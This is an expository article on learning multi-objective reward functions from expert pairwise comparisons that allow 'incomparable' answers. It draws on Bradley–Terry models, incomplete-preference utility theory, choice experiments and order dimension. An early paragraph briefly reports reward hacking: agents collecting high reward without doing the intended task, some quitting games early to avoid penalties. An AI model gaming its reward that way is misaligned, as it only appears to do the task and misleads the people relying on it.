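# Learning multi-dimensional reward functions from expert comparisons that include incomparable pairs

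## What is being learned, and from which answers?

Reward learning from comparisons is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants by showing them pairs of recorded behaviours and asking which is better. The usual methods assume that the person can rank every pair or call it a tie. A newer line of work from the Politecnico di Milano also lets the person answer that neither behaviour is better overall, because each is better on a different objective that matters. Its methods use these answers to learn several rewards at once, one per objective.

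In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts) takes an action in its current state and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. For a self-driving car, the state might include the car's position, its speed and the surrounding traffic, and the action might be to brake or change lanes. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Classical reinforcement learning also has a reward function, which assigns a number to every step. The sum of those numbers along a trajectory is its return, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

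A reward function is hard to write well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists agents that collected high reward without doing the intended task, including some that quit a game early to avoid penalties. But a person who cannot write a formula for good driving can often watch two trips and pick the better one.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

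Reward learning turns such choices into behaviour in two steps. The learner first fits a reward model, which predicts the person's choices, and then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to optimise a policy against that model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works with large neural networks. Raters compared video clips one to two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on the average pair. The two steps ran at the same time. The policy produced new clips, the raters judged some of them, and the reward model improved while the policy trained on its predictions. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for Atari games and simulated robots. Language models are now trained in much the same way, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement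 Learning from Human Feedback*). Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, but they are less useful for finding out what the objectives are.

The first step needs an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. Nearly everyone takes it from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, the Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that the expert prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ as

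$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two trajectories with equal returns get 50% each. If one trajectory's return is higher by 2, it gets 88%, and if it is higher by 4, it gets 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

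The learner then looks for the reward under which the recorded answers were most probable. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(R(\tau_i^{+}) - R(\tau_i^{-})\big),$$

where $\tau_i^{+}$ is the trajectory that the expert chose in the $i$-th of $N$ comparisons and $\tau_i^{-}$ is the other. An answer to which the model gave 88% adds 0.13 to the sum. Had the expert answered the other way, the same pair would have added 2.13, so the loss falls hardest on confident mistakes.

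Much of the theory describes a trajectory by features, a list of $k$ measured quantities $\phi(\tau)$, and takes the return to be a weighted sum of them, $R(\tau) = \eta^\top \phi(\tau)$. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the weights $\eta$ is then a logistic regression on the feature differences between the two trajectories. The negative log-likelihood is convex in the weights, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global, as Bianconi (2025) notes in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, the master's thesis in which the Milan work began.

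Adding the same constant to every return does not change the differences between returns or the probabilities that depend on them, so comparisons cannot determine the zero of the reward scale. This matters little, because the constant does not affect which policy is best.

In the 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, raters could give four answers: the first clip is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or "unable to compare". The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left the pairs that raters could not compare out of the database. The standard data still has no label for such pairs. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to improve a learned simulator of the environment, describes that data as having three labels: first, second or equal.

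### Several objectives

A single return ranks all trajectories from worst to best, but real tasks often have several conflicting objectives. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe the common workaround, in which engineers add the objectives into one number, train an agent, and adjust the penalties until its behaviour seems acceptable. They object partly because this lets the engineer make decisions that belong to others. In managing a reservoir, for example, the engineer who sets the penalties ends up deciding the trade-off between floods and irrigation, when the government or the people who live by the water should decide it.

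The alternative is to keep the objectives apart. With $d$ objectives, each step earns a list of $d$ rewards, and the sum of these lists along a trajectory is its utility vector $\mathbf{u}(\tau)$. For two trajectories, the utility difference is

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{u}(\tau) - \mathbf{u}(\tau').$$

The first trajectory Pareto-dominates the second if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, which means that $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has no negative entries and at least one positive entry. Dominance is only a partial order, because neither trajectory dominates when $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has both positive and negative entries.

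Policies are compared in the same way, using their expected utility vectors, and a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Suppose a driving task has two objectives, speed and safety, and four policies with expected utilities (9, 2), (6, 6), (2, 9) and (5, 5). The last is not Pareto-optimal because (6, 6) is better on both objectives. The other three are Pareto-optimal, and the vectors alone don't determine which to use.

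To choose among them, someone has to supply scalarization weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and combine the objectives into a single score. Equal weights favour (6, 6), while a weight of 0.9 on speed favours (9, 2), which scores 8.3 while the others score 6 and 2.7. Such weights can miss some Pareto-optimal policies. If the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), nothing dominates (4, 4), but it always scores 4 and one of the extremes always scores at least 5. If the agent may toss a coin before each trip to choose between the extremes, it gets (5, 5) on average, which dominates (4, 4), so the weights no longer miss a Pareto-optimal policy. Hayes and colleagues note that such random mixtures are not always acceptable, for instance when choosing a patient's medicine.

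Methods already exist for finding a range of policies when the reward vector is known. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained an agent to drive a simulated truck using separate rewards for arriving without a collision, driver time and energy, all of which they could express in money. At a constant speed on an empty road, the sum of driver and energy costs has a single minimum, at about 24 metres per second. The agent takes the reward weights as an input and changes its driving style when they change, without retraining.

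A haulage firm has price lists for wages, electricity and collisions, but a passenger who cares about speed, safety and comfort has no equivalent. Bianconi argues that the passenger will find it far easier to judge a pair of trips than to put numbers on each objective. In that case the learner must infer the reward vector itself from those judgments.

### Four answers to each pair

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, set up the problem as follows. The expert sees two trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and gives one of four answers:

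- the first is better ($\tau \succ \tau'$);
- the second is better ($\tau \prec \tau'$);
- indifferent ($\tau \approx \tau'$): the two are equally good;
- incomparable ($\tau \parallel \tau'$): neither is better overall, and they are not equally good, because each wins on some objective.

In this setting, "incomparable" means that the objectives conflict, although an expert may also decline to rank a pair for other reasons, such as uncertainty.

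Formally, the environment is an ordinary decision process, with states, actions, transition probabilities and a fixed number of steps, from which the reward function is missing. In its place stands an unknown function $\rho$ that assigns to every pair of trajectories a probability distribution over the four answers:

$$\rho : \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{T} \to \Delta(\{\succ, \prec, \approx, \parallel\}),$$

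where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of trajectories and $\Delta$ denotes the probability distributions over a set. Drago and colleagues call this a Markov decision process with comparisons. The learner never sees $\rho$. It sees $N$ pairs, each with one answer drawn from the distribution for that pair, so an expert who looks at the same pair twice may answer differently.

To infer rewards from answers, the learner needs a model of how the expert chooses an answer. In Bianconi's model, the expert scores both trajectories on every objective, subtracts one list of scores from the other, and gives an answer whose probability depends only on the difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Bianconi concedes that real people may do something quite different. The model implies that if one trip is 2 units faster and 2 units less safe than another, the probability of each answer is the same whether both trips were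 calm or both were frightening. It is not obvious that human judges behave like that. The Bradley–Terry model makes the same kind of assumption with a single score for each trajectory. The multi-objective Bradley–Terry (MOBT) model of Drago and colleagues extends it to four answers and $d$ objectives.

Their other main assumption is that utilities are linear in known features:

$$\mathbf{u}(\tau) = \mathbf{M}\,\phi(\tau), \qquad \phi(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \varphi(s_h, a_h).$$

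Here $\varphi(s, a)$ is the list of $k$ features of a single step, $\phi(\tau)$ is their sum along the trajectory, and $\mathbf{M}$ is the unknown reward matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Each row contains the feature weights for one objective. Because the utility is a sum over steps, a learned $\mathbf{M}$ gives a reward vector $\mathbf{M}\varphi(s, a)$ for each step, which a multi-objective algorithm needs as input. When $d = 1$, $\mathbf{M}$ is the single list of weights $\eta$ from before.

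Linearity is a weaker restriction than it looks, because the features can be complicated. An engineer can design them, or they can come from a neural network trained beforehand. Liu and colleagues state that the language model LLaMA 7B supplies 4,096 features, so two objectives would mean 8,192 unknown entries. But the assumption fails if the expert cares about something that no feature captures.

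### Four pairs of trips

Suppose that the driving task has three features, summed over a trip: kilometres covered, seconds spent tailgating, and the number of hard brakings. Suppose too that the expert's true reward matrix (with invented numbers) is

$$\mathbf{M} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is speed and the bottom row is safety. Each hard braking lowers both. The learner is given the features of each trip and the expert's answer, but not $\mathbf{M}$ or the utilities. The last column of the table gives the Bradley–Terry probability for a learner with only one reward, the sum of speed and safety.

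| First trip compared with the second | Utility difference (speed, safety) | Answer it invites | Chance of "first is better" with one summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km more, 20 s less tailgating | (2, 2) | First is better | 98% |
| 2 km more, 20 s more tailgating | (2, −2) | Incomparable | 50% |
| 1 km more, 20 s less tailgating, 2 more hard brakings | (0, 0) | Indifferent | 50% |
| 2 km more, otherwise the same | (2, 0) | First is better | 88% |

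The pair (2, 2) is easy to compare because the first trip is better under any weights. For (2, −2), a weight $w$ on speed gives the first trip a lead of $2w - 2(1-w) = 4w - 2$, which is positive when $w$ is above one half and negative when it is below. An expert with no fixed weights in mind has no reason to prefer either trip. In the (0, 0) pair, the two trips are visibly different, but the differences cancel within each objective, so no weights could favour either one.

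Summing the rewards gives 0 for both (2, −2) and (0, 0). Unequal weights would give them different totals, but only by ranking one option above the other where the expert does not.

The formal conditions that Drago and colleagues place on an expert model cover pairs in which the objectives all agree or clearly conflict. The pair (2, 0) fits neither case because it ties on one objective and differs on the other. Under Pareto dominance, the first trip is better because it is faster and no less safe.

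### Three things that can succeed or fail separately

Whether the learner can succeed, given enough answers of this kind, depends on the goal. The goal may be to recover the answer probabilities, so that the learner predicts how the expert would respond to a new pair. It may be to recover the reward vector, that is, the matrix $\mathbf{M}$. Or it may be to train policies that are good by the expert's own objectives.

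A model can predict the expert's answers perfectly and still learn the wrong reward vector. This can happen in the Bradley–Terry model because it does not fix a zero point for reward. With two objectives, it can also happen if the rows of $\mathbf{M}$ are swapped, exchanging speed and safety. The pair (2, −2) becomes (−2, 2), which is still a conflict, and (2, 0) becomes (0, 2), which is still a win for the first trip. If the expert's answers depend on how far the objectives agree and not on which objective is which, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two matrices.

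A wrong reward vector does not necessarily lead to bad policies. Swapping the rows, for example, does not change the set of Pareto-optimal policies, because dominance does not depend on the order of the objectives. But the swap would matter a lot to someone who gave the first objective a weight of 0.9, believing it was safety.

Accurately predicting the recorded comparisons does not ensure good policies either. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the learner fits its reward to comparisons of trajectories but then uses it to train an agent, and that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies. For example, a car that optimises a learned reward may drive in ways that the expert was never shown.

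## Why might a competent expert decline to rank two trajectories?

The completeness axiom of standard decision theory states that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If rationality requires this, an expert who calls two trajectories incomparable has made a mistake or has not finished thinking.

The axiom is one of the assumptions behind the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in the 1940s. The options in the theorem are lotteries, meaning gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities. A policy is a lottery in this sense, because it produces each trajectory with some probability. If $p \succsim q$ means that lottery $p$ is at least as good as lottery $q$, the other axioms are:

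- transitivity: if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$;
- independence: if $p \succsim q$, the ranking survives when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion;
- continuity: a ranking that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds in the limit.

Together with completeness, the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a single utility function whose expected value ranks every pair. A scalar reward model is trained to approximate this kind of function.

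Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that "one may doubt whether a person can always decide" between two alternatives, as the completeness axiom requires. They thought that a theory without the axiom would lead to a many-dimensional vector of utilities, but they found this less satisfactory and did not pursue it.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) considered completeness, the requirement that a person either rank any two options or be indifferent between them, perhaps the most questionable of the axioms of utility theory, because it is hard to accept even as an ideal. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will prefer another option whichever one they take, but someone who has no view about how A compares with B does not have this problem.

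Aumann kept a single utility function but weakened its requirements. The function must give a higher expected value to whichever lottery the person prefers and equal values when the person is indifferent, but there is no requirement for pairs the person does not rank. In the driving example, the sum of speed and safety is such a function for an expert who follows Pareto dominance. It agrees with every ranking the expert makes, but it also ranks pairs the expert does not, and the sum alone does not show which of its rankings the expert shares.

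### Unanimity among several utilities

The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok developed the vector idea in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2001), which appeared in a journal in 2004. (A manuscript from 2002 bears the pseudonym Manolo.) They drop completeness and keep the other three axioms. If the set of outcomes is compact, as any finite set of trajectories is, a preference satisfies those axioms exactly when there is a set $U$ of continuous utility functions such that

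$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

A person prefers one lottery to another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function in the set and higher under at least one. They are indifferent if the two lotteries have equal expected utility under every function, and have no ranking if each lottery has higher expected utility under some function. If the set contains one utility function for speed and one for safety, this rule is Pareto dominance in expected utility.

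Different sets of utilities can produce the same preference. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove that two sets do so when they generate the same closed cone, which means, roughly, that each can be built from the other by rescaling, adding constants and taking mixtures with non-negative weights. If one utility measures speed and another measures safety, adding a third that weights speed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 changes nothing, because whenever the first two rank a pair of trajectories the same way, the third does too.

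The committee's members also don't have to be the objectives an engineer would name. Suppose an expert is sure that speed deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest on safety, but can't narrow the range further. If two trips differ in (speed, safety) utility by (2, −2), the first trip's weighted advantage runs from −0.8 to 0.8 over that range, so the expert can't rank them. If they differ by (2, −0.5), the advantage runs from 0.25 to 1.25, so the expert prefers the first trip even though it is less safe. The committee that produces these answers has two members, one weighting speed at 0.3 and safety at 0.7, and the other reversing those weights. A learner that recovered this committee would represent the expert's preferences correctly, but neither of its two rewards would be speed or safety alone.

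The theorem also allows infinitely many utilities, whereas a reward vector has $d$ entries. For options without risk, *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) obtains vector-valued utilities for preferences that are, in a technical sense, not too incomplete. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) notes that a finite list of utilities always suffices for finitely many options but may fail for infinitely many. In its counterexample, each low option is paired with a high one. Each low option is worse than every high option except its partner, and nothing else is ranked. A pair is left unranked only if some utility puts its low option above its high one, and no utility can do that for two pairs. Infinitely many pairs therefore need infinitely many utilities.

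### Unranked is different from equal

Slightly improving one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. Suppose an expert declines to rank trips A and B, whose utilities differ by (2, −2). A third trip, A+, is the same as A but covers another 100 metres, and the expert prefers it to A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B, by transitivity. But A+ differs from B by (2.1, −2), which is still a conflict, so the expert may well decline again. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

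An expert who passes the test may still have only one utility. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe a threshold ordering, based on work by the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which a person notices that one option is better only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed amount. If the threshold is 1 and A, B and A+ have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1.2, the person prefers A+ to A but cannot rank either against B. A large improvement is more revealing than a small one because, with a single utility, raising A by more than twice the threshold must put it noticeably ahead of B, whereas under Pareto dominance no amount of extra speed can make A better than a safer B.

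Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that choices alone can reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them. Economists had commonly held that they could not, because a person who has to pick something will do so either way. Their test uses third options. If a person is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, then $x$ and $y$ should compare in the same way with everything else. Ok and Tserenjigmid give an example with random choices, in which a person always picks $y$ over $z$, but picks $x$ half the time against $y$ and half the time against $z$. Indifference cannot explain this, since $x$ would have to be exactly as good as both. Here $y$ is in effect a small improvement on $z$, and the person cannot rank $x$ against either.

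The method needs a third option that separates $x$ from $y$. If none is available, the rule counts them as indifferent, however different they are. The rule is also partly a convention. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) points out that requiring a preference to obey the rule does not further restrict the choices the preference can explain, so choices alone could never refute the rule.

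Noise causes a bigger problem. Ok and Tserenjigmid count $x$ as strictly better than $y$ only if the person always picks $x$. Someone who picks $x$ 99 times out of 100 therefore passes their test for indifference, though Ok and Tserenjigmid find it more plausible that this person prefers $x$ and occasionally slips. In the Bradley–Terry model no probability reaches 100%, so every choice passes the test. If the expert can answer "incomparable", the learner does not have to infer incomparability from repeated choices.

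### What people do when they may decline

Tversky and Shafir (1992) proposed in *Choice under Conflict* that people put off a choice more often when the options conflict. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) recounts an experiment on this, in which participants imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player for $99, 34% said they would wait and do more research. When it also offered an Aiwa player for $169, 46% said they would wait. Someone who ranks all the options on one scale and prefers the Sony to waiting should still prefer to buy something when the Aiwa is added.

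Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tested whether conflict causes people to decline to choose. In the first of several studies, 190 students considered four kinds of product. When offered a single pair of bookshelf speakers, 62% would buy. Adding a second pair that was about equally attractive cut this to around 51%, while adding a clearly inferior pair instead raised it to 69%. But the results did not differ significantly between equally attractive products that differed on two features and those that differed on four, although four should have deterred more buyers if difficult trade-offs were the cause.

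Dhar concluded that people decline to choose when the options are close in overall appeal and they are unsure which they prefer. In another study, 30 students thought aloud while deciding between two equally attractive products. On average, those who declined voiced 2.6 thoughts in favour of one product and 2.4 in favour of the other, while those who chose voiced 2.6 and 1.4. These findings point to near-ties, rather than conflict between objectives, as the reason people decline.

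Both sets of early experiments are now poor evidence for or against a link between conflict and putting off a choice. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, published in *Management Science*, reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total, and they do not show a robust link.

Choices between real goods provide better evidence. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed participants all 26 possible menus of two or more items from five headsets, which had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu. A second group could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other if that menu was later drawn for payment. One participant in four won a headset. About 35% of those who could decline did so at least once, and they declined about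 12 menus on average.

Of the participants who had to choose every time, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could decline. The difference came from participants who scored high on an indecisiveness questionnaire. In the most indecisive third, 47% were consistent when forced to choose, and 78% were when they could decline. In the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%.

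Part of the overall gap arises because people who decline make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus, which reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. They also fitted a model in which people have a transitive but incomplete ranking and choose only when one option beats all the others. For 81% of the people who declined, this model fitted better than ordinary utility maximisation. Utility maximisation is easy to beat here because a utility maximiser would never pay to decline, and the incomplete-ranking model fitted perfectly for only 30%. Still, most of these people seem to have declined in a fairly orderly way.

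### Conflict or uncertainty?

Orderly refusals can have causes other than conflicting objectives. The clip may be too short to judge, the question may be unclear, or the expert may be tired after several hundred pairs. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Alexis Tsoukias and Philippe Vincke, who in 1995 traced incomparability either to a defect in the data, the question or the expert's reasoning, or to a conflict that the expert perceives between the alternatives. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the economist Amartya Sen made a similar distinction in 1997. Sen called incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from unresolved conflicts of value.

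*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes, which can look the same from outside. A person who is indecisive in beliefs has one utility but several estimates of the probabilities, and the reverse is true of a person who is indecisive in tastes. Either way, the person prefers an option only if it is better under every estimate or every utility. A passenger who cares only about arriving early, but has two forecasts of the traffic, may decline to rank two routes just as a passenger torn between speed and safety would.

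People do seem to decline to choose because they are undecided about their beliefs. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, who offered participants a gamble with known odds, a gamble with unknown odds, or a random draw between the two. Both gambles had the same two prizes, so no objectives were in conflict. Half of the participants chose the random draw more than once, in a pattern that does not fit complete preferences. About a third of this group would always pay a little for the draw, which suggests that they liked randomising. Half of the group would never pay, and Cettolin and Riedl read their behaviour as indecision about beliefs.

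The headset experiments give some evidence that tiredness and missing information do not explain why participants declined to choose. Participants declined no more often late in the session than early on. The rate of declining also did not differ significantly between the experiment in which they knew they could try the headsets before their final choice and the one in which they could not. But 26 menus is a short session, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues grant that refusals alone cannot prove that preferences are incomplete.

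A learner that mistakes uncertainty for conflict will infer a trade-off that does not exist. In the earlier pair of trips that differ by (2, 0), the only difference is that one covers 2 km more. This time the footage is too dark for the expert to see how the cars were driven, so the expert answers "incomparable". A learner that treats this answer as conflict must infer that each kilometre raises one objective and lowers the other. If it assigns each kilometre +1 for speed and −1 for safety, then driving 10 km perfectly scores (10, −10) and staying in the garage scores (0, 0). Neither dominates the other, so staying in the garage can count as Pareto-optimal. Under the true rewards, the 10 km drive scores (10, 0) and dominates staying in the garage.

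More data may not correct this error. If similar pairs also appear in daylight, the expert will rank them and move the estimate towards the truth, but if long trips mostly happen at night, further answers will reinforce the error. Refusals from tiredness distort the estimate less when they are equally common across all kinds of pairs, because a model can include a general tendency to decline.

Asking again with more information, such as a longer or clearer clip, may help an unsure expert rank the trips, but an expert who sees a real conflict will probably decline again. Asking again also takes expert time, and the single label in the Milan setting does not record why the expert declined.

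### Are hard choices comparable after all?

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a different account in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), arguing that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Chang's best-known example asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Mozart still would not seem more creative than Michelangelo, so the two are not equally creative. Yet Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from the bad one up to Michelangelo. Chang holds that such a small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If that is right, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

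Under Pareto dominance, a small change in one objective can make a ranked pair incomparable. A trip that is 0.1 units slower and 2 units less safe than another is worse. If it were 0.2 units faster, the difference would be (0.1, −2), and dominance would leave the pair unranked. Few passengers would change their answer for such a small gain in speed. A model that assigns probabilities to the answers can make the change gradual, but it must still specify how much faster a much less safe trip has to be before it stops being worse.

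Critics reply that Chang's principle resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy the heap, yet removing enough grains does. John Broome argues that in hard cases "better than" is vague, with no sharp point at which one option stops being worse. On that view, an expert who declines to rank two trips may be reporting a blurred boundary on a single scale.

An expert who considers two trips on a par would have to answer "incomparable" in the Milan setting, since no other label fits. The representation theorem would still apply if the expert's rankings satisfied its axioms, because it concerns only the pattern of the rankings, not the reasons for them. The learned utilities could then predict the expert's answers well even if the expert has no such scores in mind, so it would be a mistake to label one of them "safety" based on those predictions.

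## Can such answers always be written as a reward vector, and how many objectives does it take?

If an expert judges finitely many trajectories without noise or contradiction, utility vectors for the trajectories can always reproduce the answers, but rewards for individual steps cannot always do so. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) study the conversion to both utilities and rewards in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. They assume only a partial preorder, which is a partial order that allows ties, with no hidden reward or probabilities.

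A utility vector with $m$ objectives fits the preorder if, for every two trajectories,

$$\tau \preceq \tau' \iff u_i(\tau) \le u_i(\tau') \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $\tau \preceq \tau'$ means that $\tau'$ is at least as good as $\tau$. A preference then corresponds to Pareto dominance and a tie to equal utilities.

### From a partial order to a utility vector

The economists' theorems on incomplete preferences already guarantee that a set of utilities exists, but for a finite list of trajectories we can construct it directly. The first step is to merge equally good trajectories into one item, since they must get equal utilities. This leaves a partial order without ties.

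A linear extension of a partial order ranks every pair of trajectories and keeps all the expert's preferences. A realizer is a set of linear extensions that all order a pair the same way only if the expert ranked that pair. *On hybrid order dimension* (2020) credits Szpilrajn with the first proof that every partial order has a realizer. Each ranking in the realizer becomes one objective, and a trajectory's position in that ranking is its score on that objective.

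Suppose an expert comparing four trips prefers A to C, B to C and B to D, and leaves the other three pairs unranked. The rankings (C, A, D, B) and (D, C, B, A), each listed from worst to best, form a realizer.

| Trip | Position in C, A, D, B | Position in D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 1 |

B beats C and D in both columns, and A beats C in both. The order of every other pair differs between the columns, so these two objectives reproduce the answers. A single objective could not, because it would have to rank one of A and B above the other or make them equal.

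The order dimension of a partial order is the size of its smallest realizer. Drago and colleagues prove that it is also the smallest number of objectives in any utility vector that fits. *Exact exponential algorithms for two poset problems* (2019) describes this geometrically: the items are points in $d$-dimensional space, and one is better than another if it is larger in every coordinate. Two objectives are therefore enough if the trajectories can be plotted in the plane so that one is better than another exactly when it is both higher and further right.

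### Six trips that need three objectives

Some orders do not fit on a sheet of paper. One is a finite version of Candeal's counterexample, in which each low option is worse than every high option except its partner. Mathematicians call this order the "standard example". With three low trips and three high ones, a passenger with three concerns could easily produce it:

| Trip | Speed | Safety | Comfort |
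|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $b_1$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| $b_2$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $b_3$ | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Trip $b_1$ dominates $a_2$ and $a_3$ but not $a_1$, which is faster. Of the fifteen pairs, the passenger ranks six.

Two objectives cannot reproduce these answers. For each partnership, some objective must put the low trip above the high one. If there were only two objectives, one of them would have to do this for two partnerships, say the first and second. But $b_1$ is better than $a_2$, and $b_2$ is better than $a_1$, so on that objective

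$$a_1 > b_1 \ge a_2 > b_2 \ge a_1,$$

which is impossible. With $n$ partnerships instead of three, the same argument shows that the order needs $n$ objectives.

The order dimension is only a lower bound on the number of things the expert cares about, because it depends on which trips the expert has seen. If the passenger judges only $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, all three pairs are incomparable, and two objectives are enough to fit the answers perfectly, with utilities (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), even though the passenger cares about three things.

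### Finding the smallest number

Efficient algorithms can test whether two objectives are enough. Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the test is NP-complete for three objectives or any larger fixed number. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items, and finding one would give fast methods for every problem in the class NP. Felsner and Mustață (2015), in *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem*, settled the last open case by showing that three objectives are hard to test even for orders of height two. In these orders, as in the six-trip example, no item is both better than one item and worse than another.

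Even a rough estimate of the dimension is hard to compute in the worst case. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2012), in *Graph Products Revisited*, proved tight limits on how well a fast algorithm can approximate it. *Parameterized and Approximation Algorithms for Boxicity* (2012) states that, for $n$ items and any $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ unless NP = ZPP. That equality would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm that never errs. When $n$ is 1,000, $n^{0.99}$ is about 930. A particular set of answers may be much easier than the worst case.

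An upper bound is easier to find, because the dimension of a partial order never exceeds its width, the size of its largest set of mutually incomparable items. Drago and colleagues split the trajectories into as few chains as possible. A chain is a set in which the expert ranks every pair, and the number of chains needed equals the width. For each chain they build a linear extension that places its members above everything they are incomparable with. Any two incomparable trajectories belong to different chains, so each ranks above the other in the extension built for its own chain. In the four-trip example the chains are {C, A} and {D, B}, and the method produces exactly the two rankings in the table. It runs in time polynomial in the number of trajectories.

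The width can far exceed the number of objectives a learner needs, though. Fifty mutually unranked trips have width 50, but any ranking of them together with its reverse is a realizer, so two objectives are enough.

### What the order leaves open

Noise-free answers contain no information about the size of the gaps between trajectories' scores. Raising trip B's first score from 4 to 400 changes none of the expert's answers, and neither does any other strictly increasing rescaling of an objective. The rankings may not be unique either. If trips X, Y and Z are mutually unranked, the ranking X, Y, Z and its reverse form a realizer, but so do Y, X, Z and its reverse. The compromise between two extremes is Y in the first realizer and X in the second.

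The gaps matter once policies enter, because a policy produces trajectories with probabilities. Bianconi recounts an example from the 2025 paper in which the expert has a complete ranking, $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \tau_3$. One policy produces $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ with probability 0.5 each. A riskier policy produces $\tau_1$ with probability 0.8 and $\tau_3$ with probability 0.2. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 0, the riskier policy wins by 3.2 to 3. If the worst trajectory is worth −2 instead, it loses by 2.8 to 3. Both sets of utilities fit the ranking, so the ranking does not determine which policy is better. (Noisy answers can reveal more about the gaps, because an expert's choices are more consistent when the gap is wide.)

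### Judging policies from the order alone

Drago and colleagues respond by defining dominance without assuming particular utilities. A policy dominates another if it is Pareto-better under every utility vector that fits the expert's order. When the expert ranks all the trajectories, dominance can be checked quickly by listing them from best to worst and keeping a running total of each policy's probabilities. A policy is at least as good as another if its running total is never lower. In the three-trajectory example, the totals are 0.5, 1, 1 for the cautious policy and 0.8, 0.8, 1 for the risky one, so neither dominates.

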